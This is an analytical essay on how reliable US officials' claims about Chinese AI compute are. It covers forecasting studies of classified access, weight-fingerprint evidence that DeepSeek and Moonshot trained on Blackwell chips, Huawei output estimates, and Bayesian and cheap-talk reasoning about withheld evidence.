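### Does classified access improve forecasts?

Researchers have also asked the same questions of people with and without secret information. The best-known result comes from a forecasting tournament that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, run by an academic team, entered volunteer forecasters. In November 2013 David Ignatius, a Washington Post columnist, reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data.

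No published data show that "superforecasters", the project's best volunteers, beat intelligence analysts by 30%, though people have often described the result that way. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain in *Comparing Superforecasting and the Intelligence Community* that the later study compared a prediction market for analysts with the project's best method of combining forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade shares in possible events, and the price serves as a probability. The project's method was 34.7% more accurate on 139 questions, and it used forecasts from ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters.

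Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler work for the company that grew out of the project, so they have no obvious reason to play down its success. They also note that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column, so his 30% must have come at least partly from something else, and they don't know what.

How the two sides combined their forecasts seems to explain much of the difference. The project's method gave more weight to people with good records and then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Yagudin and Arb (2022) found that the volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups used prediction markets. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The researchers also picked the winning method after seeing the results, though several others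 were within 2% of it.

It is still surprising that analysts with security clearances didn't clearly win. But they could choose which questions to answer, so an East Africa analyst might have predicted the price of the rouble for fun. It isn't known how often they had a relevant secret report. The questions also needed answers that would later become public so that the predictions could be scored, which excludes most of the facts that agencies collect secretly.

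Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports on sensitive subjects with the analysts' market's probabilities on matching questions. Because the reports used words instead of numbers, five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.30 away from what happened (counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0), and the five analysts' estimates were 0.42 away.

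Both the market and the reports came from people with classified access, so the comparison tests two ways of using the same kind of information and can't show whether access helps. The psychologist David Mandel also questioned whether the test was fair. The readers had to give their own forecasts before reading each report, and he argued that they couldn't then put those out of their minds. As technicalities and colleagues note, the readers who were most accurate in their own forecasts also made the reports look most accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. There were only five readers, but this suggests that how accurate the reports looked depended as much on who read them as on what they said.

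Mandel added that the readers' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, even though each reader worked alone. If so, the study is weak evidence for the market too. It does show how vague the reports were, since interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two people read.

Canadian intelligence analysts, who attached numbers to their forecasts, have a better record. Their probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points, compared with 31 for the American reports as the five readers understood them. The questions differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two countries. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* covers about a decade of the Canadian forecasts, while most intelligence organisations don't systematically track their accuracy.

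The American market, which no longer operates, had little effect on what the agencies wrote. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 intelligence professionals and national security officials to find out why, and considered explanations such as a lack of professional incentives to use the market's forecasts.

These studies test forecasts of future events, such as whether two armed groups will fight before a certain date. Often nobody knows the answer, so spies can't steal it. The number of chips in a particular data hall is a present fact that the owner has probably recorded. Secret access should help much more with that kind of question, so the studies are weak evidence that the agencies know no more than the public about Chinese compute.

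### Which cases come to light?

Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* that many scholars and officials think critics judge US intelligence by a handful of cases. They add that nobody can tell whether the criticism is fair, because the agencies don't systematically assess their estimates.

A biased sample can easily mislead. For example, an agency might get 80 of 100 secret facts right. If half of its failures become public, because disasters lead to inquiries, but only a tenth of its successes do, outsiders will hear about 10 failures and 8 successes and think the agency was right 44% of the time.

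The public record can also make the agencies look better than they are. Governments announced the discovery of Fordow when it suited their diplomacy, and Strategic Command quickly claimed credit for the silos. Sites that nobody has found don't appear on any list. If Iraq hadn't invaded Kuwait, it might have run its calutrons for several more years, and outsiders could have thought US intelligence understood Iraq fairly well.

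The cases also include only estimates that someone could later check. Checking them took a war in Iraq, inspections in Iran, the end of the Soviet Union, and Kim Jong Un's decision to publish photographs. Countries where such things happen may not be typical, and most of these cases involve nuclear weapons, on which the agencies spent far more effort than on most subjects. The public record is therefore not a reliable guide to how often secret estimates are right, though it is more useful for showing how they succeed and fail.

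### Factories, warheads and chips

In these cases, the agencies' advantage over the public was greatest in finding large sites they had reason to look for. They usually needed an inside source to learn what a building was for. They did worst at estimating totals of small or hidden things, and on Iraq, where they were sure of something that wasn't true.

Large data centres resemble these sites, but their use can change more easily. A missile silo has only one use, and an enrichment plant has few. A data centre can train a military model one month and serve shoppers the next, so knowing its purpose one year may reveal little about its purpose a year later.

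Nvidia's chips, legal or smuggled, are easier to count than Soviet warheads in one important respect, because an agency can at least start with the company's sales records. The Soviet Union made its own warheads in closed cities, and no foreign company had a record of them.

In another respect, Chinese AI chips are harder to count than Soviet warheads were. The Soviet state owned all of its warheads and needed to know where they were, so it had an exact inventory that a spy could in principle have found. China may have no complete count of its chips, so even a well-placed spy in Beijing might find only another estimate.

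Chips also change much faster than warheads. A warhead could stay in service for decades, so a two-year-old estimate was still useful. In two years, China could add compute equal to a large share of what it has now, and its older chips would become less important. The agencies watched Fordow for several years before they were confident of its purpose. If they took as long over a Chinese data centre, its owner might already have replaced the chips.

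## What have US officials said about Chinese compute, and how well has it held up?

US officials don't seem to have published a figure for total Chinese compute, but they have made claims about particular companies, chips and factories. They have usually declined to say how they knew. Outsiders can now check parts of several claims, because Chinese labs have released new models and engineers have taken more Huawei chips apart.

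### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

On 23 February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had trained its coming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) contains four separate claims:

- DeepSeek had Blackwell chips.
- The chips were probably in a cluster at its data centre in Inner Mongolia.
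- DeepSeek had used them to train the model.
- DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips.

The official offered no evidence and wouldn't say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond.

The official made the statement during a debate in Washington over chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump had agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but conditions on the approvals were holding up shipments. Opponents of the sales quickly cited the official's statement. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, said it showed why exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. Supporters, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argued that sales discouraged Chinese companies from catching up. The public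 doesn't know which side the official was on.

Much of the claim had already appeared in December 2025, when The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells to develop a model. According to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After server equipment companies had inspected and approved the installations, smugglers dismantled them and shipped the chips to China.

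An early version of the Reuters story, carried by Deccan Herald, described the official's news as not previously reported, but a later version credited The Information. The official added the location and the plan to remove traces. For the rest, the government may have had its own source, or the same people may have talked to both officials and The Information, so the two reports may not be independent.

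Reuters expected the model as soon as the following week. On 24 April, DeepSeek released a preview of V4, presumably the model the official meant.

### What researchers found in V4's weights

The best independent evidence came almost nine months after the official spoke. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its answers. Before training starts, software sets them to random-looking values calculated from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same values.

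The chip divides this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers determines where each value goes. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, by Kasanmascheff, gives a simplified example in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same worker puts the same values in positions 1, 41 and 81.

Nvidia's chips differ in their number of processing units, which sets the number of workers. Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H800, have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes most weights but can leave some untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. A researcher who finds the seed and layout that reproduce the untouched weights can tell which of these groups of chips created them.

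Will DePue did this for DeepSeek and other labs in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, matched the B200 or B300, and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300. When he ran the software on a real B300, it reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights exactly. An H100 couldn't reproduce them, but it did reproduce the preserved weights of DeepSeek's older V3.

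DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, so some would have matched fairly well by chance. He calculated that the best chance match should be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest result for each of his six Blackwell models was at least 49 standard deviations above it. An AMD chip with half its units switched off could produce the same layouts, but he ruled that out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the others.

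Few outsiders have checked this work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports DePue's claim that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, had confirmed the results. In mid-November the public files didn't include the data for V4-Pro, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips. Still, anyone can download the weights and the code, so the work is much easier to check than an anonymous official's statement.

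The match is strong evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells, but weaker evidence that it trained V4 on them. In principle, a lab could create the starting values on a few Blackwells and then train the model on other chips.

Labs don't seem to switch to a different type of chip often after creating a model's starting values. DePue's method was checked on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosure every time. If one lab in eight switched, 24 matches in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.875²⁴). But labs that disclose their hardware may be unlike DeepSeek, which had to use whatever chips it could get.

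### Did Huawei's chips train V4 too?

DeepSeek said it had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that Ascends had done some of the training, according to Tech Buzz China. That doesn't contradict the official, because DeepSeek could have used Blackwells for pre-training, in which the model learns from trillions of words and word fragments, and Ascends for some of the later stages that take less compute, such as fine-tuning. Huawei didn't specify which stage its chips were used for.

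In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript leaked. He reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips. The transcript is probably genuine, because Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek then paused a further funding round and that the leak frustrated Liang. But he wanted money from these investors, so he had some reason to make DeepSeek's chip supply sound secure.

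Tech Buzz China considers his four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models. For training, it estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does as much work as eight to ten Ascends, so DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would equal about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. DePue estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells (with a range of 750 to 6,000) for two to three months. The allocation was therefore large enough that DeepSeek could conceivably have pre-trained V4-Pro on it.

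The types of chip make this less likely. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's 910C doesn't support natively. The newer Ascend 950 does, but Epoch AI dates mass production of its first version to the first quarter of 2026. If the official was right to say in February that DeepSeek had already trained the model, the 950s arrived too late for most of the pre-training, though they could have helped with later stages.

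DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 mainly on Blackwells and did some of the later work on Huawei chips. According to Tech Buzz China, DeepSeek still appears to keep Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs.

### Which parts of the February claim remain untested?

| Part of the claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | DePue's analysis shows access; unnamed sources describe smuggling | Plausible |
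| Inner Mongolia | None made public | Untested |
| Use in training | V4's starting values came from Blackwells | Probably true |
| Removal of traces | At least one kind of trace survived | Doubtful |

The weights can't show whether DeepSeek possessed the chips, because it could have rented them abroad, apparently legally, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* notes. The official's suggestion that DeepSeek may have violated export controls therefore depends heavily on whether it possessed the chips, which DePue couldn't check.

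V4-Pro's match is slightly more consistent with renting than with smuggling. Nvidia mostly sells the GB200 and GB300 in racks of 72 chips, which are harder to dismantle and hide than the smaller servers that hold B200s. But this is weak evidence, because smugglers have moved servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

The two V4 models also matched different groups of chips, so DeepSeek probably used at least two sets of machines. One set could have been in Inner Mongolia and the other in Malaysia, in which case the official would have been right about only part of the hardware.

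Satellite images are unlikely to confirm where the chips are. At about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 2,500 Blackwells would need roughly 5 MW, and researchers think they can find most data centres that aren't hidden once they reach about 10 MW. An official with access to an invoice, an intercepted message or a source at the site could know the location, but nobody has published such evidence.

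The prediction about removing traces looks like the weakest part. DeepSeek released weights with hundreds of rows that it could have overwritten, and V4-Flash used the same seed as V3. But the official may have meant other indicators, such as software settings, which DeepSeek may have removed. Or DeepSeek may have planned to remove more and changed its mind. Outsiders therefore know that some traces remained, but can't tell whether the government was wrong about DeepSeek's intentions.

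### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar claim under his own name on 22 July 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote on X that Moonshot, another leading Chinese lab, had obtained servers containing GB300s and also gained access to GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. He also said Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training K3 on Fable's answers.

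Kratsios didn't present evidence publicly, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). K3 had come out the week before and unsettled American investors. The day before his post, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions against companies that steal American AI technology. The administration therefore had a reason to show that Moonshot's success rested on American chips and models.

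DePue's analysis supports Kratsios's claim about the type of chip. K3's weights match the GB200 or GB300, while Moonshot's models up to January 2026 match the older Hopper chips. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 preserved rows that DePue tested. The method can't distinguish a GB200 from a GB300, so Kratsios could be wrong about the exact chip.

Moonshot didn't plan to release K3's full weights until 27 July, five days after the post, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). Kratsios therefore couldn't have learned about the chips from the public files. The government presumably had another source, though someone may have guessed.

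DePue found Nvidia fingerprints in the newest models he could read from nine Chinese labs. Four labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group) had moved to Blackwell, and five still matched Hopper. Officials named two Blackwell users and got both right, but someone picking two of the nine labs at random would have had a one in six chance of doing the same. The press had also already named DeepSeek.

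The rest of Kratsios's claim is untested. Nobody outside government has shown that Moonshot acquired any servers or that it used chips in Thailand, and whether it bought or rented matters legally. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that officials worried about a gap in the rules that let Chinese companies acquire Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries. Moonshot might have used this route, and if so, the servers may never have entered China.

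Some industry experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two were released so close together. Their doubt is not direct evidence about the chip accusation. The two accusations appeared in the same post but may rest on different sources, so confirming one wouldn't necessarily make the other more credible.

### DeepSeek's H100s

In June 2025 a senior State Department official, again anonymous, told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, which the US had restricted since 2022. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls and was trying to use American chips remotely through data centres there. Air Freight News' *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says* has the full story.

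The only evidence the official described was for a different accusation, that DeepSeek was helping the Chinese military. The official said that procurement records for the military and the defence industry mentioned the company more than 150 times, which Reuters couldn't verify. The official wouldn't say whether DeepSeek had succeeded in evading the chip controls. That seems inconsistent with the claim about large volumes, unless "access" included chips that DeepSeek rented.

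Nvidia disagreed. Its spokesman said the company's review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully purchased H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since it didn't want customers or regulators to think its restricted chips were reaching China.

Nvidia also had some relevant knowledge. The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by Chinas military* describes company documents from 2024 about technical help that Nvidia gave DeepSeek. Engineers who help a customer train a model would probably learn which chips it was using for that work, but they wouldn't necessarily hear about others it had bought from smugglers. Nvidia and the official could therefore both be right, because Nvidia was talking about the chips DeepSeek used and the official about the chips it could get.

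Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s and had obtained them after the ban. They put the number far below the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed in January. DePue's method can't check this, because it can't distinguish H100s from H800s.

DeepSeek probably had some restricted H100s, but "large volumes" is too vague to test. Two thousand, for example, would have been about as many chips as DeepSeek said it used to train V3, but a tiny share of China's total.

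### How many chips can Huawei make?

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security, gave the clearest official number at a House hearing on 12 June 2025. He said Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascend chips and that most or all would go to companies in China, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. His answer covered only Huawei. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that a congressman had asked him whether a recent statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about 200,000 chips referred to Huawei or to all Chinese companies.

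Kessler called the figure an assessment but didn't explain how the department had arrived at it. He ran the bureau that enforces export controls, so a low number made his bureau look effective. But he also warned Congress against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly.

Later estimates are about four times Kessler's ceiling. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025, and SemiAnalysis puts shipments at 805,000, though the two estimates may share sources. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the SemiAnalysis figure equals about 550,000 H100e, while Kessler's ceiling equals at most 154,000. The difference of roughly 400,000 H100e is nearly as large as ChinaTalk's estimate of all the smuggled compute in China.

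Outside estimates were also low in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. He also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 completed chips, far below the firm's figure for shipments. In December 2025 he still considered 800,000 a very aggressive assumption. Kessler's figure was at the bottom of the public range, but the whole range now looks too low.

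The comparison may also be unfair, because Kessler could have meant only chips with processors made in China. Huawei might have had enough stockpiled TSMC dies for nearly every Ascend it shipped in 2024 and 2025. McGuire suggests that few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs contained Chinese-made dies.

If packaging ruined a quarter of TSMC's 2 million dies, Huawei would have needed about 500,000 Chinese-made dies to complete its shipments for the two years, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 chips a year, well within Kessler's limit. Even if Huawei had made all of them in 2025, it would have exceeded his limit by only a quarter.

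But Kessler doesn't seem to have mentioned this distinction in his testimony. His prediction about deliveries to Chinese companies also suggests that he meant finished chips, wherever their dies were made. Reuters had reported in April 2025 that a US investigation into TSMC could end in a fine of $1 billion or more, so Commerce knew about the stockpile by then. His ceiling may have been right about what Chinese factories could make, but it was much too low as a forecast of how many AI chips Huawei would supply that year, which is what mattered for China's compute.

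Six months later, the White House reportedly had a very different view. According to Bloomberg, its decision to allow H200 sales took account of estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted this in a letter to Lutnick. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that China might be unable to make the 910C in large numbers without TSMC, and asked for a briefing on the evidence.

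Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends of all types, of which only 430,000 are 910Cs. If "a few million" means at least 2 million, the White House figure for the 910C is more than four times Epoch's. Someone may have confused chips with dies. Both the 910C and the 950 contain two dies, so 1.5 million chips would need 3 million dies. Bloomberg's account was also second-hand, so the original estimate may have been more careful.

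The two official figures imply that Huawei's capacity would grow at least tenfold in a year, while Epoch's estimates for the same two years imply that its output would not quite double. Each official figure also suited the policy of the time. The low figure in June 2025 suggested that export controls were working, and the high one in December made it seem less risky to sell China better Nvidia chips.

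The same Bloomberg report said officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system to be as good as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. Moolenaar agreed that CloudMatrix outperforms the NVL72 when single systems are compared, but pointed out that it needs more than five times as many chips. The officials' finding was therefore reasonable for a single system but a poor guide to how much compute Huawei could supply to China as a whole.

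### TSMC's dies and China's 7-nanometre chips

The government's estimate of the number of TSMC dies has held up better. McGuire and Moolenaar both later gave totals of nearly 3 million, which is consistent with the "more than 2 million" that officials had given CSIS. TechInsights also found TSMC dies when it took apart a 910C, which is physical evidence that Huawei used them.

This is the only large number from officials that has held up well so far. The government could rely on TSMC's own records instead of estimating the total from scattered evidence. Officials had no such records for Huawei's future output, which depended on factories in China and on how much foreign memory Huawei could get.

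An older claim is harder to judge. In September 2023, weeks after Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made processor, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a House committee that the government had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. That generation of chipmaking is several years behind TSMC's best.

Huawei went on to sell millions of phones with such chips, so Raimondo's remark soon looked too optimistic. But a phone processor is much smaller than an AI die, and small dies are easier to make because each one is less likely to contain a defect. Her remark looked more accurate for AI chips once people learned that TSMC had made so many of Huawei's AI dies. By 2026 China was clearly producing AI dies in quantity, since Epoch says Huawei's 950 uses dies from a Chinese 7-nanometre process.

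Raimondo was describing what the government had evidence of, and didn't say that China lacked the ability. If her statement was accurate, US agencies either hadn't found out how much China was producing or had found that it wasn't yet producing much.

### The record so far

| Claim | What has held up | What is open or looks wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China can't be shown to make 7 nm chips at scale (2023) | Perhaps right for AI chips at the time | Wrong for phones before long |
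| TSMC made over 2 million dies for Huawei | Later counts and a teardown support it | Exact total |
| DeepSeek has many H100s (June 2025) | It probably had some | How many |
| Huawei can make at most 200,000 chips (June 2025) | Possibly right for Chinese-made dies | Total output was about four times higher |
| Huawei can make a few million 910Cs in 2026 (December 2025) | Nothing yet | Probably much too high |
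| DeepSeek trained on Blackwells (February 2026) | Access, and probably training | Ownership, location, removal of traces |
| Moonshot used GB300s (July 2026) | Access to GB200s or GB300s | Purchase, Thailand |

Counting these claims as hits and misses would be misleading, because the result depends on how finely you divide them. The February claim could be counted as one partial success, or as one probable success, two open questions and one doubtful prediction. Vague claims are also harder to refute than Kessler's, which included a number and a date.

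US officials have been most accurate about which kind of chip a particular lab was using. They have been less accurate about how many chips Huawei could make, except when TSMC could supply the figure. Nobody outside government has confirmed where any lab's restricted chips were or how it got them, although these details would matter most in a prosecution.

On 14 July 2026 Kessler gave Congress the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200s had begun shipping to China, Legis1 reports. This statement should be easier to check, because the sales were legal and Nvidia is a listed American company whose accounts should eventually give outsiders some idea of the quantity.

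An official figure for smuggling would be much harder to test. According to ChinaTalk, CNAS's estimate for 2024 ranged from 17,500 to 780,000 chips, with a median of 140,000. If one official said 25,000 and another said 500,000, both figures would fall within that range, so the public estimate couldn't show which was wrong.

The claims about DeepSeek and Moonshot also concern very little of China's compute. DePue's best estimates for the five Blackwell training runs he examined, including those of MiniMax and Ant Group, total 6,600 to 9,250 chips. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* reports about 12,000 from the same investigation. At 2.5 H100e per chip, DePue's range comes to roughly 17,000 to 23,000 H100e, or about 1% of the compute researchers think is physically in China. The government could be right about all of these runs and still not know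 how much other compute China has.

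## How should an outsider weigh a claim whose evidence is withheld?

Outsiders waited almost nine months for independent evidence about DeepSeek's chips, and they may never get any for many official claims about Chinese compute. Until they do, they have only the official's word. Officials are usually more likely to say something if it is true, so outsiders should treat the statement as some evidence, but not as an established fact.

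### How far should one statement move an estimate?

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 60% chance means odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance that the official would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if the claim were false. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

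In February 2026, an anonymous official claimed that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips. Suppose an outsider already thought this 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1), partly because The Information had reported something similar two months earlier. If an official were five times as likely to make the claim when it was true as when it was false, the odds would rise to 7.5 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

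But the official may have been repeating what The Information's sources said. Suppose there was a 10% chance that an official with separate evidence would make the claim if it was true, and a 2% chance if it was false. That gives the ratio of 5. If we add a 14% chance that an official would pass on the earlier story whether or not it was true, the two chances become 24% and 16%, the ratio falls to 1.5, and the probability rises only to about 69%.

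These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often officials make such claims falsely. The table shows how much the answer depends on both inputs.

| Probability before | After a ratio of 1.5 | After a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 56% | 83% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 97% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Two people can therefore agree about how reliable an official is and still disagree about the claim, because they started with different probabilities.

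### What makes a statement stronger evidence?

An anonymous official risks very little by making a claim. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Crawford and Sobel modelled a well-informed sender who can say anything to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In their model, the sender in effect divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range the true value falls in.

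Suppose smuggled compute could be anywhere from 0 to 1 million H100e, with every figure equally likely. An official knows the true figure but wants the public to believe one 100,000 higher, to win support for tighter controls. If he gave exact numbers, the public would learn to subtract 100,000, and he would then have a reason to add more. He can credibly convey at most whether the figure is below or above 300,000.

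That dividing line works because an official whose true figure is exactly 300,000 wants the public to believe 400,000. If he says "low", the public expects 150,000 on average, and if he says "high", it expects 650,000. Both are 250,000 away from 400,000, so he has no preference between them. Officials with lower figures do better by saying "low" and those with higher figures by saying "high", so the public can believe either answer. If the official wanted to exaggerate by 250,000 or more, nothing he said would be credible.

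An outsider should be wary of treating a precise number as a precise measurement when it comes from an official who has a stake in the matter. *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes the two extremes. If the sender and receiver want the same thing, the sender can reveal everything, and if their interests are exactly opposed, the message carries no information. The interests of officials and the public are usually somewhere in between.

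Real officials also face consequences for being wrong. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it. An official who gives his name and a figure that others will soon be able to check is closer to verifiable disclosure.

Specific details help only if someone can check them. The February official said DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, but a cluster of that size is probably too small for satellites to confirm, so he risked little by naming the place. Adding details also makes the whole claim less likely to be true. If there were a 69% chance that DeepSeek had the chips, and a 70% chance that they were in Inner Mongolia if it did, there would be only a 48% chance that both were true.

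An official's claim is weaker evidence when his policy interests would have led him to make it whether or not it was true, and it can be stronger evidence when it goes against those interests. If the head of an export-control bureau admitted that smugglers had brought in a million H100e, he would embarrass his own bureau, so the admission would be stronger evidence than the same number from someone campaigning for a bigger enforcement budget.

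A harder problem is that officials choose which secrets to release. Suppose an agency has 20 reports on smuggling, 10 suggesting that it is rising and 10 that it is falling. An official who wants stricter rules can accurately quote three that suggest a rise. He could have found three such reports whether smuggling was rising or falling, so quoting them does little to show which is happening. An outsider would learn more by asking what the full set of reports shows, though officials will rarely answer.

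### Why silence need not mean ignorance

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied a similar problem in business. Managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when publishing it would affect only the share price. If investors knew a manager had a forecast, they would take silence as bad news, and managers with anything better to report would publish. But investors may not know whether the manager has a forecast, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look uninformed.

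The same can happen with smuggled chips. Suppose again that the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1 million H100e, but the official can't lie and now wants it to look low, to make his bureau seem effective. There is a 50% chance that he has a figure. If he does, he will release anything below about 590,000 and withhold anything higher, because 590,000 is what the public will expect if he says nothing.

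On these assumptions, silence lowers the chance that he has a figure from 50% to about 29%, but any figure he does have is high. His silence is therefore some evidence of ignorance and some evidence of bad news, and an outsider can't tell which explains it. We learn even less from an intelligence agency's silence, because it keeps most of what it knows secret regardless of the content.

Dye later found in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to learn whether the firm has received information. Congress could have a similar effect by publicly ordering an annual estimate of Chinese compute. If the agencies then confirmed that they had delivered it, outsiders would know that the agencies had an estimate, even if its contents stayed secret.

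### Good and bad reasons for withholding evidence

If the February official had described an invoice or an intercepted message, DeepSeek might have worked out who leaked it or which phone was unsafe. The United States could then have lost a source of information about the company's next chips. According to War on the Rocks, a national security publication, secrecy also lets advisers speak more candidly to policymakers, though unscrupulous officials may abuse it.

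The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson use the term "disclosure dilemma" for the choice between exposing a violation and protecting the source. They argue that international bodies can ease it by receiving intelligence and keeping it secret, as the IAEA can. No such body exists for AI chips, so a government has to choose between telling the public, a few allies or nobody. In the University of Chicago's *When governments share their secrets and when they don't*, Carson said he still hadn't worked out how to balance democracy with the usefulness of secrecy.

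An official may also withhold evidence because it is old, weak or contradicted by other reports. An outsider cannot distinguish this from protecting a good source, so the refusal alone should hardly change the odds that the claim is true.

Withholding evidence is more suspicious when the government could have released something useful with little risk. An agency can't name an informant in a data centre, but it can often point to a commercial satellite image or a customs record that anyone could have found. If officials repeatedly make claims that would have left such public traces and never point to any, an outsider has reason to give their claims less weight.

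### People tend to overrate secrets

Secret information is sometimes better than public information, but people also seem to give it extra weight because it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, people recommending a position on foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

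In the second experiment in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, people rated documents that appeared to come from the State Department and the National Security Council as higher in quality when the documents were secret. In one test, which the researchers described in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, subjects read two real government papers from 1995 about stopping a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Across the studies, people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret, and thought decisions based on it were wiser.

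Because the content was the same, the difference came from the label. But the experiments don't show how much weight real secret information deserves. A person who knew nothing else about two documents might reasonably guess that the secret one was better. Counting secrecy again after judging the source and the content would be a mistake.

Anonymity may have a similar effect. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) draws on two survey experiments with nationally representative samples to argue that statements from unnamed officials can increase public support for military action, because people infer that the policy is succeeding. The result may not carry over from military action to chips.

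As a simple precaution, an outsider can imagine the same claim coming from a named think tank analyst who offered no evidence. If the official's claim deserves more weight than the analyst's, the reason should be specific, such as access to TSMC's records or a history of being right about similar claims. "He must know something we don't" is too general a reason, because it would apply to every official on every subject.

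### Does the form of the statement matter?

Officials make claims in several forms, and some involve more checks than others. The table starts with the form that usually deserves the least weight.

| Form | Main check | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous briefing | The reporter's judgement | Nobody answers publicly for a mistake |
| Named statement or post | The official's reputation | It can go further than the analysts did |
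| Testimony to Congress | Questions, and penalties for knowingly lying | An honest answer can be narrow or mistaken |
| Formal intelligence assessment | Review by analysts, often from several agencies | The agencies may share one bad source |
| Indictment | Prosecutors expect to prove it in court | It gives one side and covers one case |

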